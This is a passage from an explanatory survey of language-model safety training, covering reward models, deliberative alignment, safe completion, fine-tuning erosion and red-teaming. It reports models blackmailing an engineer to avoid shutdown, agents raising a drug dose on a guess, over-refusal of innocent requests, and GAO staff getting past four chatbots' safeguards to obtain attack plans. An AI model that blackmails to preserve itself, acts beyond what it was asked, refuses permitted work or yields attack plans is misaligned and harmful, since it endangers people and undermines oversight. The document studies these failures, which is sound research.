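Helpfulness and harmlessness did not always conflict. Some helpfulness tests pair a correct answer with one that looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. On one of these, the harmlessness models chose the correct answer 65% of the time and the helpfulness models only 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models harder to deceive. It may instead simply lower the scores they give to eager, polished answers, which would also improve their accuracy on this test.

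Researchers looked for the source of the conflict between the two goals in the models' neurons, the small units whose activity determines a model's output. They selected the 10% of neurons most active on each goal's data. About half of the selected neurons were the same for both goals, compared with roughly 30% in a random selection.

When they then switched off the shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons linked to only one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points. They also copied the activity of the shared neurons from a specialised model into a mixed one. On harmlessness tests, copying from the helpful model and copying from the harmless model tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, but on helpfulness tests there was almost no such pattern. The two goals therefore seem to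 compete for the same neurons, but the evidence comes mostly from the harmlessness tests.

The results of switching off neurons in the specialised models are harder to interpret. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in a harmlessness model lowered its score on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised its score on helpfulness tests. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in a helpfulness model lowered its helpfulness score by 7 points and raised its harmlessness score by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that neurons that support one goal interfere with the other.

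The damage itself could explain much of this. On XSTest, the harmlessness models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% when they should have preferred a refusal, and rose from 6% to 33% when they should have preferred an answer. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if the models were choosing more randomly, which would raise accuracy where they had nearly always been wrong.

These reward models are far smaller than those behind current assistants, and Anthropic had already found in 2022 that larger models handle a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data better. Some of the dataset's "harmless" replies are also nonsense, which adds to the problem because a reward model that learns faithfully from them will undervalue useful answers. By contrast, Anthropic found that mixing in comparisons of summary quality did not reduce accuracy on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

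### Giving the model the policy

Comparisons show which answer people preferred but not the rule behind the choice. A developer can instead write the rules down and have a model apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), the best-known early example, a model judges answers by a set of written principles, and its judgments replace human labels about harm in the training data. If the developer decides that an assistant should give safety advice to people who will take a drug anyway, it can change a sentence in the principles and have the model relabel the data. But if the model misreads a principle, it may repeat the mistake across the whole dataset.

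OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies another weakness in methods of this kind, which use the principles only to help produce the labels. The model being trained never sees the text of the principles, so it has to work out the rules from examples and may get difficult cases wrong.

Deliberative alignment teaches the model the safety policy itself. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to be helpful without using any safety data. It then puts the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt and has the model respond to a range of requests. If a user wants to slip a poisonous plant into a roommate's food, the model might write that the policy forbids helping with violence and the user has stated a violent aim, so it should decline.

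A second model, which also has the policy, filters out bad responses. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it, so the model learns to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the policy, again using a model that can read the policy as the judge. People write the policy, but they don't have to write or label the training answers.

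OpenAI used this method for its o1 model and reported both fewer harmful answers and fewer unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives later results for several models tested with known jailbreaks. On requests about non-violent crime, o3, which had learned to reason over the policy, gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4o. On requests about violence, the rates were 0.8% and 4.5%. But GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so the gap could come from reasoning in general as well as from learning the policy.

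Related methods have also worked outside OpenAI. *STAIR* trains a model on comparisons between individual steps of its reasoning about safety. A Llama model trained this way scored 0.88 on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, 0.15 higher than the best competing method.

Knowing the policy doesn't help a model that fails to notice when it applies. Yuan and colleagues published excerpts of o3's reasoning about the two pyrotechnics questions it had handled inconsistently. o3 treated the dry version as a technical calculation, but when it reasoned about the blunt one, it recalled the rule against instructions for using weapons and refused. OpenAI had trained it only to choose between complying and refusing.

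### When neither yes nor no fits

A model that can only comply fully or refuse handles dual-use questions badly, even if it applies its policy consistently. For example, 1,000 people might ask the same question about a virus. One wants to make a weapon, 99 are researchers who need the same laboratory details as the attacker, and 900 would be satisfied with a general explanation. The model must either help the attacker or turn away 999 innocent people. If it could give a general explanation instead, it would serve the 900 and give the attacker little, but the researchers would still not get the details they need.

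Safe completion adds this middle option. OpenAI kept the first stage of deliberative alignment but taught the model to answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and suggest something else. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model declines to advise on theft, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

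OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, models were supposed to refuse if a prompt asked for advice on breaking the law, or looked too much like it did. The new policy restricts answers that would make harmful action materially easier. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not explain how to carry them out. Intent still matters when the user states it. Someone who says they want to blow up a building should get a refusal even if the information they ask for would otherwise be allowed.

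The largest change is to the reward used in reinforcement learning. One reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and another gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1. The final reward is their product:

r = h × s.

An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative, including a well-explained refusal. The scores below are invented to show how the formula works for a dual-use question.

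| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe next steps | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

If OpenAI added the two scores instead, the dangerous answer would get 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplication gives the dangerous answer a score of zero however helpful it is. It also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal, which the 2022 training did not.

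As the last row shows, an answer that breaks the policy slightly can receive a higher reward than one that follows it perfectly, if the extra detail makes it useful enough. Yuan and colleagues say that the method should maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the two scores lets greater helpfulness make up for a small violation. Training on this reward could therefore prevent severe violations while encouraging some mild ones.

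### What the safe-completion comparisons showed

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completion. They also compared two released models, o3, which was trained with refusals, and GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion. The controlled experiment is better evidence about the method because the released models differed in many other ways, but the comparison of released models is better evidence about what users received.

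The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Another model judged whether each answer broke the relevant policy and, if it didn't, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled experiment, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same overall on clearly innocent and clearly malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably mild, which fits the weakness in the reward. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompts, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

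The controlled model's helpfulness rose by more than a full point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on innocent and dual-use ones. It gained on malicious prompts without giving criminals more of what they wanted, because the 1-to-4 scale rewards useful refusals: a bare refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2 and a suitable alternative can get 3. For innocent users worried about over-refusal, the small gains on innocent and dual-use prompts are the ones that matter.

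Safe completion also made the failures less serious. A model that did not see OpenAI's policy rated how much harm each unsafe answer could do. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers on these prompts, so the number of moderately or highly harmful answers fell as well as their share. In the controlled experiment on biological weapons, the two methods were equally safe, and safe completion scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

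A grader that applies OpenAI's policy could favour a model trained on that policy, so Yuan and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, with three to five reviewers for each part of the comparison. The reviewers didn't see the policy or know which model wrote each answer. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The results for GPT-5 Thinking and o3 were similar.

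This is good evidence that safe completion beats refusal training on both safety and helpfulness for the kinds of prompts OpenAI tested. However, by ordinary judgment, one answer in ten was still unsafe or close to it.

Safe completion helped less in OpenAI's faster model, gpt-5-main, which answers without extended reasoning. According to the GPT-5 System Card, gpt-5-main handled requests about illegal activity significantly better than GPT-4o, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe completion. But it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual outputs low in severity. Against known jailbreaks, it performed about as well as GPT-4o. Perhaps a model needs to reason before answering to find a response that is both safe and useful, but the two GPT-5 models differed in other ways too.

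Some researchers want a model to explain its refusals better without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes, so that its refusals include reasons and constructive alternatives. This could provide much of what Yuan and colleagues measured as helpfulness on malicious prompts. It would do less for the 900 people with an innocent question about a virus, who need an answer.

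### Is the trade-off a law?

All of these methods can make a model refuse more acceptable requests along with the harmful ones, just as a stricter classifier does. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 5% of acceptable ones. With a stricter cut-off, it might refuse 98% of harmful requests but also 20% of acceptable ones.

A model that understands requests better could stop 98% of the harmful ones while refusing only 5% of the acceptable ones. It would still face a trade-off between the two, but from a better starting point. OpenAI reported a Pareto improvement, which makes something better without making anything else worse, for o1 in 2024, and the controlled experiment with safe completion came close to one.

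The most recent example is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to attach excessive or judgmental warnings to its answers. OpenAI ran the safety tests without the filters and other safeguards used in deployment, so the improvement is in the model itself.

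One model did better than another on both safety and helpfulness. This could not happen if the same fixed trade-off applied to all models, so the result is strong evidence that a gain in safety need not reduce helpfulness.

It is hard to tell which training method improved Astra's judgment. OpenAI changed the pretraining data, the grading in reinforcement learning and the training against jailbreaks, among other things, and Astra is also a more capable model. Any of these changes could have contributed. To isolate the effect of one, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in that change, as Yuan and colleagues did in 2025.

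The choice of test prompts may also exaggerate the improvement in safety. OpenAI built its main benchmark around conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding ideally. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each independently fails on a random 5% of conversations. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 95%. OpenAI doesn't specify which models' failures it used, and its benchmark is unlikely to be that extreme, but the selection favours newer models. OpenAI also cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

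Training a model to judge requests better can't remove the trade-off when innocent and malicious users send exactly the same words, as when a researcher and an attacker ask for the same laboratory details about a virus. The model can tell them apart only with other information, such as earlier messages or what the developer knows about the user. OpenAI can give Astra safety signals from across a user's conversations, and it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when the system flags a user as potentially high-risk. A researcher flagged by mistake will get more refusals.

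## Do the gains survive new situations and further training?

A model that rarely produces unacceptable outputs on a safety test may produce them more often in use or after further training. Safety tests usually resemble the training that came before them, but users ask for things that neither covered. Many models are also trained further, because developers keep adding skills and customers fine-tune models on their own data.

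### Why safety training may not carry over

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why safety training can fail. One is that a model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness did in Anthropic's reward models.

The other explanation is that safety examples cover a narrower range of situations than the model's abilities do. Pretraining includes almost every subject and style of writing on the web, while safety training includes only the situations someone thought of. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of conversations in which it declines to help someone poison a roommate. A company then gives the model access to its email, where the model finds a secret it could use to threaten an employee. The model can write the threatening message, but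 none of its safety examples involved an email account or a chance to do harm that no user had asked for.

Each explanation has a different remedy. If the aims conflict, the developer can change how the reward weighs them, as OpenAI did by multiplying helpfulness and safety scores. If the examples cover too few situations, the developer needs more varied examples or examples that teach something more general.

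Early safety training also seems to have been shallow. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that a model's refusals depended on only the first few tokens of its answer. This matters because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 50% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request as if to comply, and a 90% chance of giving the harmful content after such an opening. The overall chance is 45%. If safety training cuts the first number to 0.1% but leaves the second at 90%, the overall chance falls to 0.09%, which looks excellent in a test.

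Suppose a customer fine-tunes this model on thousands of ordinary questions with direct answers. This makes the model more likely to answer straight away, and the chance of a compliant opening rises to 25%. The overall chance of a harmful answer rises to 22.5%, although nothing in the new data was harmful. If the original safety training had also cut the chance that a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer, from 90% to 10%, the overall chance would be only 2.5%.

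Qi and colleagues studied models that answered immediately. Many current models reason first, which gives them more text in which to recognise a harmful request. Researchers have since learned more about the coverage problem, mostly by studying models that act as agents.

### Training on other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models from several companies into fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude Opus 4, blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried to correct it.

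They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story might.

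In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have tied good behaviour to a particular character, and the model didn't always play that character in the scenario.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Sonnet 4 on cases like those in the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, kept about 10,000 answers in which the AI did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The results were surprisingly poor, so they tried other kinds of data.

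| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A set almost three times as large of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

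The researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, to get answers that reasoned about ethics. They removed these instructions before training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses a similar step. The AI in the examples behaved well with and without the instructions, so the drop from 15% to 3% must come from something in the answers other than good behavior, most likely the reasons they included.

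In the advice data, unlike in the test, a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks it over with them. Yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, where training on dilemmas like the test's brought little improvement.

Good reasoning made both kinds of training data effective. The advice data was unlike the test, but as the last row of the table shows, it reduced misbehaviour by only three percentage points before the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. The strongest argument for training on data unlike the test is that the test stays informative. If a developer trains on blackmail dilemmas and the model stops blackmailing people, the test can no longer show whether anything else has improved. Anthropic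 trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on dilemmas like the test. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model falls back on by training a base model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave admirably. Narrators in the stories described the character's thinking. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none was written to match the blackmail scenario. After a little general training as an assistant, the model's blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

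Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models get most of their factual knowledge from documents. Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they hadn't only memorised the text. Still, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Opus 4.5.

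The researchers then checked whether the benefits survived reinforcement learning. They further trained four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already been trained on the constitution documents, and those three kept their lead. But this further training was also meant to make the models less harmful, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment doesn't show whether the lead would have lasted through long training on coding or on pleasing users.

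Even crude variety in the training data helped the model improve faster on the dilemmas. The researchers added descriptions of tools and more complicated system prompts to ordinary chat training, though the tools were of no use for the requests. Apparently it was enough for some safety examples to look a little like an agent's work.

### How far do such gains usually reach?

Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and that Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemma tests. But seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer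 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two statements are compatible, since most attempts could generalise poorly while a few well-chosen ones do much better. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and found a few whose effects carried over unusually well, judged mainly by three scenarios. They say these tests can't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. Lindsey was giving a judgment about what commonly happens, in a post on research priorities that reports no new experiment on this point.

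*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. In it, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations with an automated auditor, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours. But in every case somebody had already identified the fault and built a test for it, which developers can't do for situations nobody has thought of.

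OpenAI has reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios can teach traits such as truthfulness, and that the improvement spreads to many other tests. OpenAI did not release the training data, so in *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the result with their own. The replication worked on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subject areas it wasn't trained on and held up better when instructed to play a bad character. Results on other models were much weaker. The researchers suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less to gain.

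Unwanted behaviour can carry over too, even after developers try to remove it from the training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that tended to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario and to get confused about the date. Both behaviours came largely from the teacher model that wrote its training answers. Deleting certain prompts and their answers did not remove the behaviours, but keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them did.

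Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible reasons without settling on one, but their result fits a gap in coverage. Deleting an example leaves the model with no guidance for that situation, so it may generalize from the teacher's other answers. A good answer to the same prompt provides that guidance.

### Agents that act before they check

An agent can do serious damage while carrying out an acceptable request. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this kind of failure with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. A user's request might leave out something important, such as the new dose when a patient needs more of a diabetes drug. The agent chooses a tool and an input, a second language model simulates the result, and this repeats until the agent declares the task finished. A third model, which has a list of the task's risks that the agent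 never sees, then scores the whole record from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

In the drug example, a small Qwen model found that the patient was taking 1,000 mg twice a day and raised the dose to 1,500 mg on a guess, without asking anyone. It received 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Typical scores for different kinds of behaviour show how the two measures can differ.

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
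|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Uses tools to find a safe approach, then acts | 3 | 3 |

Plaut planned to train four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to be more helpful, expecting their safety to decline. But the models were not very safe to begin with. Like 15 other open-weight models, they usually acted at the first opportunity without finding out whether the action was right. The four models' developers had given them safety training, but it had apparently not prepared them for this kind of task. Anthropic found the same gap in Claude 4, and here it appears in models from four other companies.

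So Plaut first had to make the models safe. The training data came from 27 models that each attempted every task, producing 3,888 records in total. Plaut paired records of the same task whose scores differed by at least two points. He then used direct preference optimisation to train the models on pairs chosen for safety, for helpfulness or for the average of both. He used half the tasks for training and half for testing. To keep the models from merely learning what one grader scores highly, he trained on the scores of one grading model and tested with another.

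After safety training, the Qwen model asked for the missing dose. Plaut then trained the safer models on helpfulness and compared three versions of each: one trained only on safety (S), one trained only on helpfulness (H), and one trained on safety first and helpfulness second (S,H). The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (safety of S,H − safety of H) / (safety of S − safety of H).

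Plaut found an average persistence of 84%, both with β at 0.05 and with β at 0.1. Persistence would be 84% if, for example, S scored 2.5 for safety, H scored 1.5 and S,H scored 2.34. The 95% confidence intervals were 79% to 90% and 76% to 94%, respectively. The lowest persistence for any single model was 64%.

When Plaut reversed the order, training models on helpfulness first and safety second, an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained at the lower β and 4% at the higher one. Neither average was clearly different from zero. The penalty for drifting from the reference model applied equally in both orders, so it can't fully explain why the safety gains lasted.

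The choice of pairs may explain part of this asymmetry. The two records in a pair had to differ by at least 2 points. An agent that notices a missing dose and offers clear options typically gets 2 for helpfulness, and the scale stops at 3, so no record could score high enough to be preferred over it in a helpfulness pair. Helpfulness training therefore did not directly train the models to abandon this behaviour. Unsafe completion typically gets 0 or 1 for safety, so it could be the rejected record in many safety pairs. With a smaller minimum gap, the second round of training might have eroded more safety. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

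### Safer or more helpful, but not both

Less reassuringly, Plaut also found that across all the training runs, models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A single straight line accounted for 77% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.77). Training on both qualities at once did not avoid this tradeoff, since the result fell on the same line.

Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the training records (R² = 0.01), and some records scored well on both. GPT-5.1, one of the 27 models, averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. The trained models could therefore have learned to look up what they needed before acting, but they mostly learned to act more or to act less.

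Small models may lack the skill to do better, since choosing the right tool, reading the result and adapting the plan is much harder than pausing to ask a question. Plaut's use of an average for the combined score also matters. An outright refusal and a fully helpful but very unsafe completion both average 1.5, and few pairs differed by the required two points. Multiplying the scores would give both responses zero and the careful completion 9. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which multiplies its scores, improved both safety and helpfulness, but on chat requests and with much stronger models. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is the training method, the small amount of combined data or a deeper conflict.

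### When later training undoes earlier training

Most earlier studies found that further training easily weakens a model's safety. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on ordinary datasets such as mathematics, code and general questions. Models like these might give harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did so for 19% to 31%.

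A small extra network, with 3% to 4% as many parameters as the main one, brought the rate below 1% without retraining the models. It reads the model's internal activity and sends harmful prompts to a refusal. This suggests that fine-tuning had left enough information inside the model to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, even though the model no longer acted on it. Accuracy on the ordinary tasks stayed within about 1% on average. However, mathematics problems rarely look dangerous, so this result is little help in predicting whether the system would wrongly refuse a parent's question about poisonous houseplants.

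Other values can fade in the same way. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on 3,000 synthetic documents that showed compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on instructions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

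A follow-up paper, *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), tested whether the subject of the later training matters. It started with a Llama model that had been trained on the compassion documents and scored 60.2% on the English questions. One copy was fine-tuned on 5,000 general requests, such as summaries and brainstorming, and another on 5,000 coding problems. The copy trained on general requests fell to 35.7%, while the one trained on coding scored 65.2%, about the same as before. In one question, a farmer considers culling wild horses that are ruining the pasture. The model trained on general requests discussed permits and a price per head. The model trained on coding also listed culling, but it added fertility control and rehoming as options and mentioned the difficulty of killing the animals humanely.

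Seawell and colleagues recommend using coding data to preserve values, but their own reinforcement learning results make this look optimistic. After only 1,500 prompts, the model trained on coding scored 30.3%, half its starting level, and the one trained on helpfulness scored 15.4%. The two also learned from different reward models, so the difference in subject matter may not explain the gap between their scores.

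Training on the general requests may have harmed the model in ways that have little to do with compassion. The dataset is known for careless answers, and the model trained on it scored 22% on the benchmark's control questions, down from 56%. A claim about wider moral reasoning is even less certain. The coding model led by 25.5 percentage points in one run on 67 English questions, but in a second run on questions in three languages, it led by 2.8 points on the English ones. The difference in compassion is better supported, since it appeared in both English and other languages.

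### Why did safety last in one study and fade in others?

Model size doesn't explain the difference, because Plaut, Aliev and colleagues, and Seawell and colleagues all used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. This limits what we can conclude from their results about the largest current models.

Plaut's use of agents doesn't explain the difference by itself, since Plaut cites two 2025 studies in which further training on harmless data made agents less safe. Those studies, like the chat studies, defined safety as declining harmful requests. Most of Plaut's tasks were legitimate, and in such tasks the careful action is often also the helpful one. A user who wants a prescription updated is better served by a question about the dose than by a guess, whereas a user who wants help poisoning a roommate gets nothing they want from a refusal. The most likely explanation seems to be that training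 on helpfulness conflicts less with care in legitimate tasks than with refusing harmful requests, and so is less apt to undo it.

The later training data differed too. Plaut's second round used the same sort of task as the first, and its pairs showed almost no link between helpfulness and danger. Aliev and colleagues trained models to imitate direct answers, which could easily weaken a refusal that depends on the first few words. Training on the compassion documents came before training on general requests unrelated to animals, while training on Anthropic's constitution documents came before reinforcement learning that also rewarded good behaviour. Separating these causes would require teaching one model both to decline harmful requests and to check before acting, then giving it a single course of helpfulness training and measuring how much of each behaviour remained.

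Part of the disagreement also comes from the choice of measure. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 80% of harmful prompts before safety training, 3% after it, and 25% after further, ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning has made harmful answers about eight times as common, yet by Plaut's formula 71% of the safety gain has persisted. Even if 84% had persisted, the model would give harmful answers to about 15% of those prompts, five times as many as before the fine-tuning.

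## What does red-teaming find, and what can it not show?

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a model produce unacceptable outputs, such as guessing a drug dose or blackmailing an engineer. The aim is to find situations that nobody has thought of yet, so that developers can test for them and use them as training data. Developers and outside groups also use red-teaming to test how safe a model is, on the view that a model is safer if skilled attackers have to work harder to make it fail.

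### From a finding to a retest

Suppose a model nearly always warns against mixing bleach with acidic limescale remover. But a tester finds that when the user says a professional cleaner recommended the mixture, the model agrees in 30 out of 100 attempts. The developer can pair each of these 30 answers with a better one that explains the danger, and add similar pairs in which a plumber or decorator gives the advice. The developer then runs another round of preference tuning and tests the model again. The figures below are invented.

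| What the user says | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|
| A professional cleaner recommended the mixture | 30% | 0% |
| A hotel manager recommended the mixture | 28% | 3% |
| The user has tried the mixture before and felt fine | 25% | 20% |
| A professional cleaner recommended gloves and an open window | 1% | 9% |

If the developer retested the model with only the original wording, the problem would seem solved. The new examples included no hotel managers, so the drop from 28% to 3% means the model learned something general about experts who are wrong. It learned much less about users who trust their own experience, and it now sometimes objects to a cleaner's good advice. A developer can discover these two problems only by keeping some attacks out of the training data and including innocent requests in the retest.

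### An early large study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 Anthropic study by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, used red-teaming for both purposes. In the study, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, as in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, and after each attempt they rated how well it had succeeded. The researchers used such choices to train a reward model for harmlessness, then used it to build safer models for the workers to attack.

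Researchers compared four kinds of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model, and the second was prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The third generated 16 replies and showed only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning to write replies that the reward model scored highly.

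Larger models were harder to attack when they were trained by reinforcement learning, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack at every size, but often because they gave evasive replies, which a count of successful attacks doesn't penalise.

The number of attempts also makes the search look broader than it was. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so most of the dataset reflects what they thought of trying.

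### Does fixing known failures prevent new ones?

The most direct evidence comes from *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng, Michael and colleagues, which tested defences against several known strategies for getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers gave each defence one example of each strategy, then trained it on many similar examples written by a language model. The best defence, a classifier that checks users' inputs, cut the success rate of those strategies more than 240-fold, and that of new variants more than 15-fold.

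A 15-fold reduction from one example is impressive, but the benefit was far smaller when the attacks changed slightly. The result also comes from a separate classifier, and training the model itself might generalise better or worse. Evidence about entirely new kinds of attack is scarce, partly because researchers can't test against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Developers can at least estimate how likely their next finding is to be a new kind of failure. Using a rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, they divide the number of kinds of failure found exactly once by the total number of findings. If a team has 200 findings, including 30 kinds that turned up only once, about 15% of its next findings should be of a new kind. If only two kinds turned up once, the figure is 1%. The rule assumes that the team keeps searching in the same way, so it is little help in predicting what a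 different team would find.

Companies now automate much of their red-teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes programs that generate attacks, and the company repeatedly added these attacks to the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers. The programs can try far more variations than people can, but the classifiers may be best prepared for the kinds of attack these programs tend to produce.

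### Attack plans from four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the finished products ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how GAO staff covertly obtained attack plans from all four. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms and randomly assigned each to a scenario, either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

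All four provided usable information, including targets, locations and timing, in less than 12 hours each. In every case GAO's prompts triggered safeguards, with platforms refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were viable.

A single success proves that an output can be elicited, and GAO had one from every platform. It tested the products as the public uses them, so the models' training and the safeguards around them were together not enough to prevent these outputs. But the tests don't show which product is safest, because GAO tried only one scenario on each platform, and it identifies the results only by letter. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so someone else might take more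 or less than 12 hours.

It is harder to judge how much the chatbots would help a real attacker. The information was not new, but GAO found that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That would matter to someone who lacks patience or doesn't know where to look. To measure the chatbots' effect properly, researchers would have to give the same planning task to two similar groups, one with a chatbot and one without, then have experts compare the plans.

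### One prompt or a long conversation

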